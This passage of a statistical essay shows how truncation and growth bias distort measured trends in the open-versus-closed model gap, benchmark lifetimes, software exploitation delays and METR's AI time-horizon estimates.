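| 24 months | 39% | 5.5 months |
| 48 months | 22% | 5.8 months |

The true mean rises sixfold, but the visible average rises by little more than a month. With a few dozen cases, random variation would easily hide a rise that small. The share of models matched (middle column) distinguishes the possibilities well, but calculating it requires a list of the unmatched models.

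### How growth shortens the delays people see

Growth in the number of cases distorts waits even when the record goes back a long way. Suppose the number of closed models released per month grows as e^(rt). A match that happens today after a wait of x months involves a model released x months ago, when releases were lower by a factor of e^(−rx). Among the matches seen today, waits therefore have a density proportional to

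f(x) × e^(−rx)

If waits are exponential with a mean of 12 months, f(x) is proportional to e^(−x/12), and multiplying it by e^(−rx) gives another exponential with a mean of 1/(1/12 + r) months. If releases double every 6 months, r = ln 2 / 6 ≈ 0.116 per month, and the mean wait among today's matches is about 5 months.

| Releases double every | Average wait among matches seen today |
|---|---|
| No growth | 12.0 months |
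| 24 months | 8.9 months |
| 12 months | 7.1 months |
| 6 months | 5.0 months |
| 3 months | 3.2 months |

Steady growth in releases lowers the average wait but doesn't create a downward trend. If releases have doubled every 6 months for many years, the average stays at about 5 months. A false trend appears when growth starts or speeds up. If releases were flat until 2022 and then began to double every 6 months, the average would drift from 12 months towards 5, and someone charting waits by match date would conclude that open developers had become more than twice as fast.

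If the growth rate r is known, the analyst can reverse the bias by weighting each case by e^(rx), where x is the wait. But with a doubling time of 6 months, a 24-month wait gets 16 times the weight of an immediate match, so one or two slow cases can determine the result. Following each release cohort forwards is safer, since growth doesn't change how waits are distributed within a cohort.

### What the published gaps measure

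Published estimates of the gap between open and closed models define it in several ways, which give different answers even with perfect data. Suppose leading closed models scoring 100, 110 and 120 come out in months 0, 6 and 12, and later ones follow at the same pace. Suppose also that open models match each one exactly 8 months after its release.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Time between closed and open models reaching the same score | 8 months |
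| On each day, time since the closed leader pulled ahead of the best open model, averaged over days | 5 months |
| At an open release in month 8, time since a closed model first scored at least as high | 8 months if the open model scores 100, 2 months if it scores 101 |

In the second row, the gap is 2 months on the day an open model matches a closed one, because the next closed model is already 2 months old. The gap grows by a day every day until it reaches 8 months, then drops back to 2. In the third row, one extra point makes the newer closed model the reference, and the gap shrinks by 6 months.

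The research group Epoch AI used the first method in October 2025. It scored models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and measured the horizontal distance between the open and closed lines at each score that both had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. This average excluded scores that only closed models had reached. For example, OpenAI's o3 had scored 144.2 in April 2025, while the best open model with a score, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, had 139.6. The average may therefore have excluded a wait that had already lasted six months.

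However, Epoch warned that its October estimate probably overstated the current gap because it hadn't yet scored some of the newest open models. Its later data confirm this. A July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B eventually scored 145.8, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's revised 142.2 and close to o3's revised 147.3. So an open model may have matched o3 after about three months, before Epoch published its estimate. A model can be reliably counted as unmatched only up to the date of the last thorough evaluation.

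In May 2026, Epoch AI switched to the second method and found that the gap averaged four months from January to May. This average includes the time that unmatched models have waited so far. It differs from the average time to a match, but probably by less than a month, because Epoch's data show closed models setting new records on at least four dates in those five months. Epoch describes the gap as slightly larger than in its October estimate. This is poor evidence of a trend because the change is well within the October estimate's interval and the two numbers come from different methods.

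The rule for what counts as a match has a larger effect. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. Requiring the open model to have a higher score outright raises the gap from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3), while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5 (interval 150.8 to 161.4). Kimi K2.6 fell short under the stricter rule but could easily count as a match under the looser one.

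Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the third method with a different index. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model first reached its score of 337. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, although neither model had changed. No open model had reached the score of 368 held by the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, so that score didn't contribute a lag. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the same rule and stated this limitation explicitly. The open model GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60.

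A look-back can understate how long open models take to catch up, because the closed model it starts from may still be ahead. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model of July 2024, 71 days behind. Counting back 71 days gives 13 May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. But on the scores that SemiAnalysis compiled, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

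All of these estimates probably understate the gap, for two further reasons. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, where developers can't train them on the questions. Epoch and Raschka both point out that companies may have stronger closed models they haven't released, in which case the gap is measured from too late a date.

### Are open models catching up faster?

Open models caught up faster between 2022 and 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in November 2022, took about 20 months to match, since SemiAnalysis considers it matched in July 2024. The wait was about 14 months for GPT-4, by Epoch's count, and seven for GPT-4o. Truncation can't explain this decline, because even GPT-4o has been out for two and a half years, long enough to observe a 20-month wait. Three hand-picked models and two scoring systems are weak evidence, but the drop is large.

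There is less reason to think the trend has continued. Dborin's June 2026 post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* showed that a straight line through recent lags would reach zero on that date. The average lag over 18 benchmarks in the same post was flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure was 93 days.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses time-horizon data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and expects open models to handle tasks as long as those closed models handle now in four months. It also reports that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, so the lag can't stay constant if both doubling times hold.

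The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trailed the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI also found that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. Until an open model matches them, the gap is measured back to the date of the jump and grows by a day each day.

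Later evidence fits that pattern. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open model matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this estimate to 16 October 2026, which places the matching closed score between mid-March and mid-April, around the time of the jump. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two ranges don't prove that the gap widened, but the earlier narrowing may not have lasted.

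To prepare for an early catch-up, defenders would need to know not only the average time but also how soon open models match the first fifth of closed ones. In the six-model example, this takes 3 months, half the median. Kaplan–Meier curves are usually most precise early on, when most cases are still under observation.

### Are benchmarks being solved ever faster?

A popular chart shows how long each AI benchmark lasted before models solved it, with shorter lifetimes for newer benchmarks. If the chart includes only solved benchmarks, it is right-truncated, and the points would slope downwards even if benchmark lifetimes had not changed. In December 2026, for example, a benchmark from January 2025 can appear only if models solved it in under two years. Faster creation of new benchmarks would add the growth bias.

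In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by including unsolved benchmarks. They examined 60 language benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old and found that 29 were saturated, meaning that scores could no longer reliably separate the best models. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, but they had also had more time to become so. We would expect this pattern even if benchmark lifetimes had never changed, so it doesn't support the claim that models solve new benchmarks faster.

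The study recorded whether each benchmark was saturated at one point in time, but not when it became saturated. If a 40-month-old benchmark was already saturated, it lasted at most 40 months, and if it wasn't, it will last longer than that. Statisticians can estimate a survival curve from such bounds, but they can't distinguish a change in lifetimes between cohorts from the effect of age, because each cohort appears at only one age.

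The selection rules also affect which lifetimes are in the sample. Akhtar and colleagues took many of their candidate benchmarks from developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025, and required those benchmarks to appear in at least five reports. A benchmark that models solved in 2020 would probably have gone out of use before 2022 and so be missing from the sample, which is called left-truncation. A new benchmark that models solved within months might never reach five reports. Both effects favour benchmarks that last, although the researchers added other benchmarks to fill gaps.

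The date of saturation is also hard to pin down. Akhtar and colleagues calculate

saturation index = exp(−R²)

where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model gets 95% and the fifth gets 92%. The researchers' standard setting treats the test as if it had only √400 = 20 questions, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. This gives R ≈ 0.39 and an index of 0.86, which they class as high. Using all 400 questions gives R ≈ 1.72 and an index of 0.05, which they class as low. Across the 60 benchmarks, the ranking was similar under both settings (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same class.

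Saturation can reverse. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes benchmarks on which progress stalled for a long time and then resumed in a burst. An analyst who recorded the start of the stall as the end of the benchmark's life would underestimate its lifetime.

A better test would compare cohorts of benchmarks at the same age. Suppose that within 24 months of release, models solved 4 of the 10 benchmarks from 2021 and 12 of the 20 from 2024. The rise from 40% to 60% couldn't come from truncation or from the growing number of benchmarks, because the percentages include unsolved benchmarks and every benchmark has the same follow-up time. It might still come from a change in the kind of benchmark people build.

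A chart of benchmark lifetimes can exaggerate their decline even when no cases are missing. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted unusually long, is now saturated, along with many other classic reasoning benchmarks. If one generation of models solves benchmarks of all ages in about 2026, a benchmark from 2021 will have lasted five years and one from 2025 only one. The models' progress is real, but the steep fall in lifetimes comes from subtracting different release dates from the same end date.

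## Is the time from a software flaw's disclosure to its exploitation collapsing?

The time from disclosure to exploitation has probably not collapsed since 2022, although it may well have shortened before then. The best-known evidence for a collapse is the Zero Day Clock, a website that shows the median delay falling from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to zero for those from 2025. The recent figures are too low because slow attacks on new flaws haven't happened yet. The oldest figures are probably too high because the catalogues that date the attacks started years after the flaws became public.

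### What the Zero Day Clock measures

Sergej Epp, head of security at the software company Sysdig, created the Zero Day Clock, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*. It measures the time from when the US National Vulnerability Database publishes a flaw's CVE record to the first confirmed sign that attackers have used the flaw. The Clock covers only flaws with such a sign, which Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* puts at about 3,500, or 1.5% of those published since 2018.

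The attack dates come mostly from catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The security company VulnCheck's catalogue supplies 74% of the dates, and that of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supplies 7%. The other 19% are dates on which somebody published working exploit code. The Clock uses these for flaws from before 2022 that have no good date in the catalogues.

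Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* groups the flaws into cohorts by the year in their CVE number. An audit in May 2026 reproduced these figures:

| Year of flaw | Exploited flaws | Median delay in days | Exploited by the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 22% |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% |
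| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 68% |

Many people attribute the trend to AI. Tom's Hardware, for example, ran the headline *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) uses the medians to argue that an EU law on product security rests on the outdated assumption that manufacturers have time to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it.

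### An unchanging process with a collapsing median

Suppose attackers exploit a fifth of each year's exploited flaws on the day of disclosure. They exploit the rest after delays that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 days, and none of this changes from year to year. After w days of follow-up, the share of eventual exploits that an analyst can see is

F(w) = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − e^(−w/700))

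After one year, F is 0.525, so almost half of the exploits are still to come. The median delay among the visible exploits is 57 days, when F reaches half of 0.525. The share exploited on the day of disclosure appears to be 38% (0.2 / 0.525). After 90 days, F is only 0.297, so same-day exploits make up 67% of the visible ones and the median delay is zero.

| Follow-up | Median delay in days | Exploited on the day of disclosure |
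|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 329 | 20% |
| 5 years | 289 | 21% |
| 3 years | 221 | 24% |
| 2 years | 155 | 28% |
| 1 year | 57 | 38% |
| 90 days | 0 | 67% |

The Clock's data are right-truncated in the same way. At the time of the audit, flaws from 2025 had 4 to 16 months of follow-up, and those from 2026 had less than 5. The site lists this problem, which it calls right-censoring, as a limitation that makes recent delays look shorter, but it does not correct its published medians for it.

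The audit doesn't help with this problem, because it checked that the same data and rules give the same numbers. The close fit of the Clock's exponential curve (an R² of at least 0.98) doesn't help either, since truncation also produces a smooth decline. Mayoral-Vilches reports the same collapse in the EU's vulnerability database, but truncation would tend to produce one there too.

Real delays are more uneven than those in the invented process. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, fitted a curve to the delays in CISA's catalogue and found that the risk of a first attack falls as a flaw ages. In the lower part of the range they recommend, the daily risk at 90 days is about a tenth of the risk on the first day. But the risk disappears very slowly. Aviatrix's *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog*, a security vendor's analysis, found that CISA had listed 74 of 1,612 flaws at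 least ten years after disclosure, so even the 2018 cohort is incomplete.

Such truncation can't explain the whole decline. The invented process still has a median of 289 days after five years and 221 after three, while the Clock gives 68 days for 2021 and 5.3 for 2023. Something else must have raised the early figures or lowered the later ones.

### Old flaws with late dates

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that CISA opened its catalogue on 3 November 2021 with 287 flaws. If one of these flaws had been disclosed on 1 March 2018 and exploited within a week, using its listing date as the exploitation date would still give a delay of 1,343 days.

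An old flaw with a CISA date can't show a short delay, however quickly attackers exploited it. The minimum delay is 1,038 days for a flaw disclosed in 2018, 673 days for 2019, 307 days for 2020, and zero for flaws disclosed just before the launch in 2021. A chart of these delays would fall by about a year with each disclosure year even if attackers had exploited every flaw immediately. Late dates also make same-day attacks look delayed, so the Clock's 19% for 2018 is probably too low.

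The Clock takes few of its dates from CISA, and it avoids some of these absurd delays by using the publication of exploit code to date the exploitation of older flaws. But exploit code can be published years before or after an attack. The substitution also means that the Clock's figures for 2018 and 2025 partly measure different things.

Grouping CISA's catalogue by year of listing shows the backlog clearly. Aviatrix counted 555 flaws listed in 2022, with a median of 1,484 days between disclosure and listing. The delay was this long because CISA was still adding old cases.

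| Year of listing | Listings | Median days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from November) | 311 | 468 |
| 2022 | 555 | 1,484 |
| 2023 | 187 | 15 |
| 2024 | 186 | 35 |
| 2025 | 245 | 30 |
| 2026 (to 5 June) | 128 | 44 |

The backlog makes attackers appear to have become a hundred times faster between 2022 and 2023. Since then, the median has, if anything, risen. These medians aren't directly comparable with the Clock's, because a listing year mixes new flaws with old ones that attackers have only just started exploiting, but they show no sign of a collapse.

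### What an exploitation date records

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, traced the exploitation date of each flaw in a large public collection back to the record that supplied it. On 3 November 2026, the collection held 3,758 identifiers with evidence of exploitation, 3,756 of them with a usable date.

| Source of the date | Flaws |
|---|---|
| A catalogue's listing | 2,401 |
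| First detection by a decoy system | 875 |
| A post in a Telegram channel, sorted by a language model | 343 |
| A report that repeats a catalogue's listing | 87 |
| Other reports | 50 |

About two-thirds of the dates therefore record when somebody added a flaw to a catalogue. Of all the dates, 1,041 fall on days when a catalogue listed or imported a batch of old cases. Even the decoy systems, which are placed on the internet for attackers to probe, can detect only attacks that happen after their owners start watching for a particular flaw.

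The number of flaws that seem to have been exploited before disclosure depends heavily on how the dates are classified. In the researchers' first run, in October, 2,225 of 5,620 exploitation dates (40%) were actually dates on which somebody had published exploit code. Correcting this cut the number of flaws that seemed to have been exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Another catalogue had filled in 375 of its listing dates with the flaw's own publication time, accurate to the second. Treating these as real dates would have raised the number of flaws exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157.

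After the corrections and with the batch days excluded, the median delay was 298 days among flaws with evidence of exploitation after disclosure. The study doesn't compare years, so it can't show whether attackers have become faster. But it shows that a few data-handling choices can create most of the apparent cases of exploitation before disclosure.

Jericho, in *Zero Day Clock*, criticizes the Zero Day Clock site for defining its end point as confirmed exploitation in one place and as the availability of an exploit in another. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources. An earlier version of the site's method did measure the time to the "first working exploit", and it included the dates when people posted proof-of-concept code on GitHub. The current version includes only flaws with confirmed exploitation, which answers part of the criticism.

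Jericho also points out that almost nobody kept systematic lists of exploited flaws in 2018. Security tools at the time often detected general patterns of attack without recording which flaw was involved, so analysts had to match attacks to CVE numbers later. Jericho dates the launch of CISA's catalogue to October 2022, almost a year after the actual launch, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact date.

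The start of the delay is unreliable too, because the public may learn of a flaw before its CVE record appears. For example, Progress Software published an advisory about its MOVEit file-transfer product on 31 May 2023, and the CVE number followed on 2 June. An attack that began on 1 June, a day after the advisory, would count as exploitation before disclosure.

Errors like this inflate the number of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the public knows about them. For 2024, Jericho found 320 zero-days on the Clock and 89 in VulnDB. Much of the difference may come from counting every same-day case on the Clock as a zero-day. Jericho thinks the chart shows skewed data more than anything else, but concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the Clock's raw data.

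### Can truncation make an average negative?

By August 2026, the Clock's average delay for 2026 had fallen to −23 hours. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, accepts that a partial year makes recent delays look too short, but argues that this bias can only pull an average towards zero. On this view, the average may change as more attacks come to light, but it will stay negative.

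A small change to the invented process shows why this is wrong. Suppose attackers exploit a fifth of the flaws 10 days before disclosure, and the rest after the same exponential delays as before. The true average is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 700 = 558 days. After 30 days of follow-up, however, only about 4% of the slower exploits have happened, after 15 days on average. The average of the visible cases is

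(0.2 × (−10) + 0.034 × 15) / (0.2 + 0.034) ≈ −6 days

The average becomes positive after about two months and then keeps rising towards 558. Gerlach is right that the average can be negative only if some attacks happen before disclosure, but such attacks need not have become more common.

Gerlach also notes that the Clock removes the most extreme 5% of cases at each end before averaging, and infers that most exploitation must now precede disclosure. In the example, this trimming lowers the average to about −8 days because it removes the slowest exploits, the only ones raising the average. Early attacks make up 86% of the visible cases but only 20% of all cases.

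Flaws disclosed in 2026 had up to eight months of follow-up by August, so a 30-day follow-up is too short for a realistic comparison. If disclosures were spread evenly from 1 January to 21 August, the same process would give an average of +21 days. If the early attacks came 45 days before disclosure instead of 10, the average would be about −1 day. The Clock describes 30 to 90 days as typical for attacks that begin before disclosure, so an unchanging process could plausibly produce the published figure.

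The average for 2026 has also been unstable. Jericho quoted 1.6 days, the audited table gives 2.4 days, and Gerlach's figure is −23 hours. Truncation alone would make the average rise during the year as slower attacks appeared. The fall between May and August therefore needs another explanation, such as faster attacks, revised records or chance in a very small cohort.

### Comparing cohorts fairly

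A fair comparison would follow every cohort for the same length of time, include all disclosed flaws in the denominator, and use the date an attack was first observed. Suppose vendors disclose 50,000 flaws a year and attackers eventually exploit 500 of them on the timetable of the unchanging process. Attackers would then exploit 148 within 90 days, or 0.30% of all disclosures, every year. If the slower attacks came twice as fast, that share would rise to 0.38%.

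*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gave every flaw the same follow-up period by counting only those that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE records, and excluding records too recent to have had 90 days. The median delay from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with 2026 covering records up to mid-July. CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws by the day of the record, with no trend. On the Clock, by contrast, the share exploited by that day doubled over the same years, from 34% to 68%.

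This is the best evidence against a recent collapse, but it doesn't rule out every kind of speedup. It covers only flaws that CISA lists quickly, uses listing dates, and leaves out flaws that nobody exploited within 90 days. If slow attacks became twice as fast in the invented process, more of them would fall inside the 90-day window. The median within that window would stay at zero, and the same-day share would fall from 67% to 52%, as though attackers had become slower.

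Including all disclosed flaws avoids that problem. The Clock's table gives the number of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure, which depends much less on follow-up than the median does. Dividing it by Aviatrix's count of CVE records published each year gives a rough rate:

| Year | Exploited by the day of disclosure | CVE records published | Rate per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 151 | 21,950 | 6.9 |
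| 2022 | 153 | 26,431 | 5.8 |
| 2023 | 212 | 30,949 | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 298 | 40,704 | 7.3 |
| 2025 | 261 | 49,972 | 5.2 |

The number of flaws that attackers exploited immediately rose by 73% from 2021 to 2025, but the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled. The share exploited immediately shows no upward trend, although the 2025 figure may still rise as investigators discover more early attacks. Recent years also include many CVE records for flaws that attackers would probably never exploit, including records that the Linux kernel project began issuing in 2024. The overall share could therefore stay steady even if the share were rising among the flaws that interest attackers.

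The same counts help explain the sharpest recent drop in the Clock's median, from 68 days for 2022 to 5.3 for 2023. The two cohorts have almost the same number of flaws exploited after the day of disclosure, 297 and 293. The main difference is that the 2023 cohort has 59 more flaws exploited on or before that day. When such cases approach half of the total, a small increase is enough to bring the median close to zero.

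VulnCheck's analysis avoids the Clock's truncation by grouping flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 such flaws for 2025, including old ones that attackers had only just started to use. Of these, 29% had been exploited by the day their CVE record appeared, compared with the Clock's 54% for flaws numbered in 2025. VulnCheck supplies most of the Clock's dates, so the choice of cohort probably explains much of the gap.

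VulnCheck's share was up from 23.6% in 2024, but a change in the company's own work could explain the rise. Its staff published the CVE records for 81 of the 884 flaws, in some cases after learning of attacks. If all 81 counted as exploited by the day of publication, removing them would lower the share to about 22%. Garrity, who also signed the Clock's call to action, calls the timing of attacks in the two years "highly consistent". Lbath and colleagues report that VulnCheck found the share flat again in the first half of 2026.

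Nobody has yet met all three conditions at once, mainly because catalogues rarely publish the date of the first attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy want catalogues to give that date separately from the listing date, and Jericho asks the same of CISA. Analysts could then calculate the share of all disclosed flaws that attackers exploit within 90 days.

### Evidence that attacks have become faster

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has the strongest evidence of a real decline. Its average time from a fix to the first observed attack fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to 5 days for 2023. These figures come from a team that tracks attacks, so the launch of public catalogues is less likely to have distorted them. Truncation could still have lowered the 2023 figure, because Mandiant published it in 2024, before anyone could have seen the slowest attacks. But if Mandiant published the earlier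 figure similarly soon after the period it covers, truncation would have lowered both, and much of the fall would be real.

This decline can't be evidence of AI-driven attacks because, as Lbath and colleagues note, it happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025, a further drop of 12 days that is harder to interpret. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, 97 were zero-days. Such an average depends heavily on how far back investigators can trace the earliest attacks. If they discovered that attacks on 10 out of 100 flaws had begun 120 days earlier than previously thought, the average would fall by 12 days without any change in the attackers' speed.

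Attacks that begin long before disclosure aren't new either. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş examined records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. The Clock would exclude an attack that long because it drops any case that began more than 180 days before disclosure.

AI has made faster attacks possible in demonstrations. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could turn public fixes for web browsers into working exploits within hours, and that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six releases of Firefox from public information. Attackers have used AI agents in some real incidents, but nobody has been able to attribute a measurable share of intrusions to them. Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days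 from 2020 to 2025.

Defenders could face many more urgent cases even if attackers have not become faster. Organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. If attackers immediately exploited the same share of them, urgent cases would more than double. CISA's listings have grown more slowly so far. CISA added 128 in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 300 a year, which is 22% more than in 2025.

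The 90-day comparison also stops before the rise in reported cyberattacks in autumn 2026. Those reports concern the number of attacks rather than the delay between disclosure and exploitation, but that delay may also have changed. Flaws disclosed in September don't reach 90 days of follow-up until December, so they can only now be compared with earlier flaws over the same length of time.

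## Does the way human task times are measured distort the time-horizon trend?

Errors in human task times have little effect on the long-run trend in AI time horizons, but over a year or two they could create an apparent change of pace or hide a real one. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates how long software tasks take by timing people who attempt them, then tests AI agents on the same tasks. Its estimates exclude people who failed, much as a catalogue of exploited flaws excludes flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

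### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

For most tasks longer than a minute, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so successes after 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4). If nobody has succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate.

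AI agents then attempt each task several times (about eight in the original study), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. Fitting the curve to the agent's successes and failures gives h and β. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, to keep variants of one puzzle from dominating the fit.

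The average β is about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). An agent with that slope and a time horizon of 1 hour would have these predicted success rates:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' time horizons against their release dates. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). They rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which was above the line and suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a different statistical model to METR's newer data, which leave out the earliest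 AI models, and got a doubling time of 4.3 months.

When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, doing better on easy tasks can lower its measured time horizon. In March 2026, METR examined the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the time horizon fell to 9 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

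### People who gave up

The HCAST collection supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute. People succeeded in 61% of their attempts at its tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and only 110 of its 189 tasks had at least one success. On tasks shorter than a minute, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

A person who works for 8 hours without finishing is a right-censored case, and leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter.

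Kwa and colleagues left failures out because collecting enough attempts to model how human success depends on time would have been expensive, and because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI agents. Some lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or quit early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. When the researchers applied their method to the people, the resulting time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR would pay for up to 8 hours of work per task.

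The researchers accepted that this choice makes the time ratings too short, especially for long tasks, where success rates were often below 50%. They concluded that they might be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR added that survival analysis of the failed attempts would increase the measured task lengths.

Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two stop at 8 hours without an answer. The median time among the three who finished is 3 hours. With Kaplan–Meier estimation, the share of people still working falls to 80% at 2 hours, 60% at 3 and 40% at 4, so the median is 4 hours.

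| Method | Task length |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes, as METR calculates it | 2.9 hours |
| Median of the successes | 3 hours |
| Kaplan–Meier median | 4 hours |
| Log-normal curve fitted to all five attempts | 5.4 hours |
| Total working time per success | 8.3 hours |

The median of a log-normal curve is also its geometric mean, so the 5.4 hours is the closest equivalent to METR's 2.9. It depends on the curve having the right shape beyond 8 hours. The last row divides 25 hours of work by three successes to estimate a different quantity, the total time people would spend if they tried one after another until somebody succeeded. METR used this definition for several outside benchmarks in 2025, but not for its own tasks, and noted that the difference may make time horizons on its own tasks look low by comparison.

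Survival analysis would make less difference if people gave up early. If the two people in the example had quit after 1 hour, the Kaplan–Meier median would be 3 hours, the same as for the successes alone, because both would have left before anyone finished. The method assumes that quitters would have needed about as long as everyone else. That assumption may be reasonable for someone who got bored, but not for someone who had no idea how to continue. METR's payment scheme encouraged early quitting, so a standard survival analysis might recover only part of the missing time.

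### When an error changes the doubling time

Task lengths can be wrong without distorting the trend. Suppose METR's rating for a task that really takes time t is

measured length = c × t^a

where c and a are constants. If the true time horizon starts at H and doubles every D months, it is H × 2^(T/D) after T months. The measured time horizon is then

c × (H × 2^(T/D))^a = c × H^a × 2^(aT/D)

It doubles every D/a months. On a log scale, the exponent a changes the line's slope, and the constant c only moves the line up or down.

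| Exponent a | Error in the ratings | Measured doubling time if the true one is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Long tasks rated too short relative to short ones | 8.8 months |
| 0.9 | The same, but milder | 7.8 months |
| 1 | None, or the same percentage at every length | 7 months |
| 1.1 | Long tasks rated too long relative to short ones | 6.4 months |
| 1.25 | The same, but stronger | 5.6 months |

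Some of METR's choices mainly affect c. Kwa estimates that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make task lengths about 25% longer. If that percentage were the same at every length, the doubling time wouldn't change. The people METR times also know less about a project than those who normally work on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and says that its ratings probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

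This second error may not be constant. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on a few real software problems that the project's maintainers had already solved. The contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as the maintainers on three 5-minute problems, but less than 6 times as long on one that took the maintainers 20 minutes. If this ratio falls as tasks get longer, then progress measured in maintainers' time is faster than METR's trend. Four problems are far too few to establish this, and the contractor's solution to the longest one still needed changes before it could be used.

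Omitting failed attempts makes the exponent a less than 1, because people fail more often on longer tasks. The effect on the long-run trend is modest because METR's tasks span a wide range of lengths, which Kwa puts at a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If the shortest ratings were correct and the longest were half the true length, the true range would be 14.3 doublings and a would be 0.93. A measured doubling time of 7 months would then correspond to a true one of 6.5 months.

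### A benchmark with an exponent above 1

The original study contains an example of the opposite error. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source software projects. Its developers had asked annotators to guess how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Time horizons on these problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for METR's own tasks over a similar period.

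To check the guesses, METR timed people on six of the problems:

| Annotators' category | Length used in the analysis | Average time people took |
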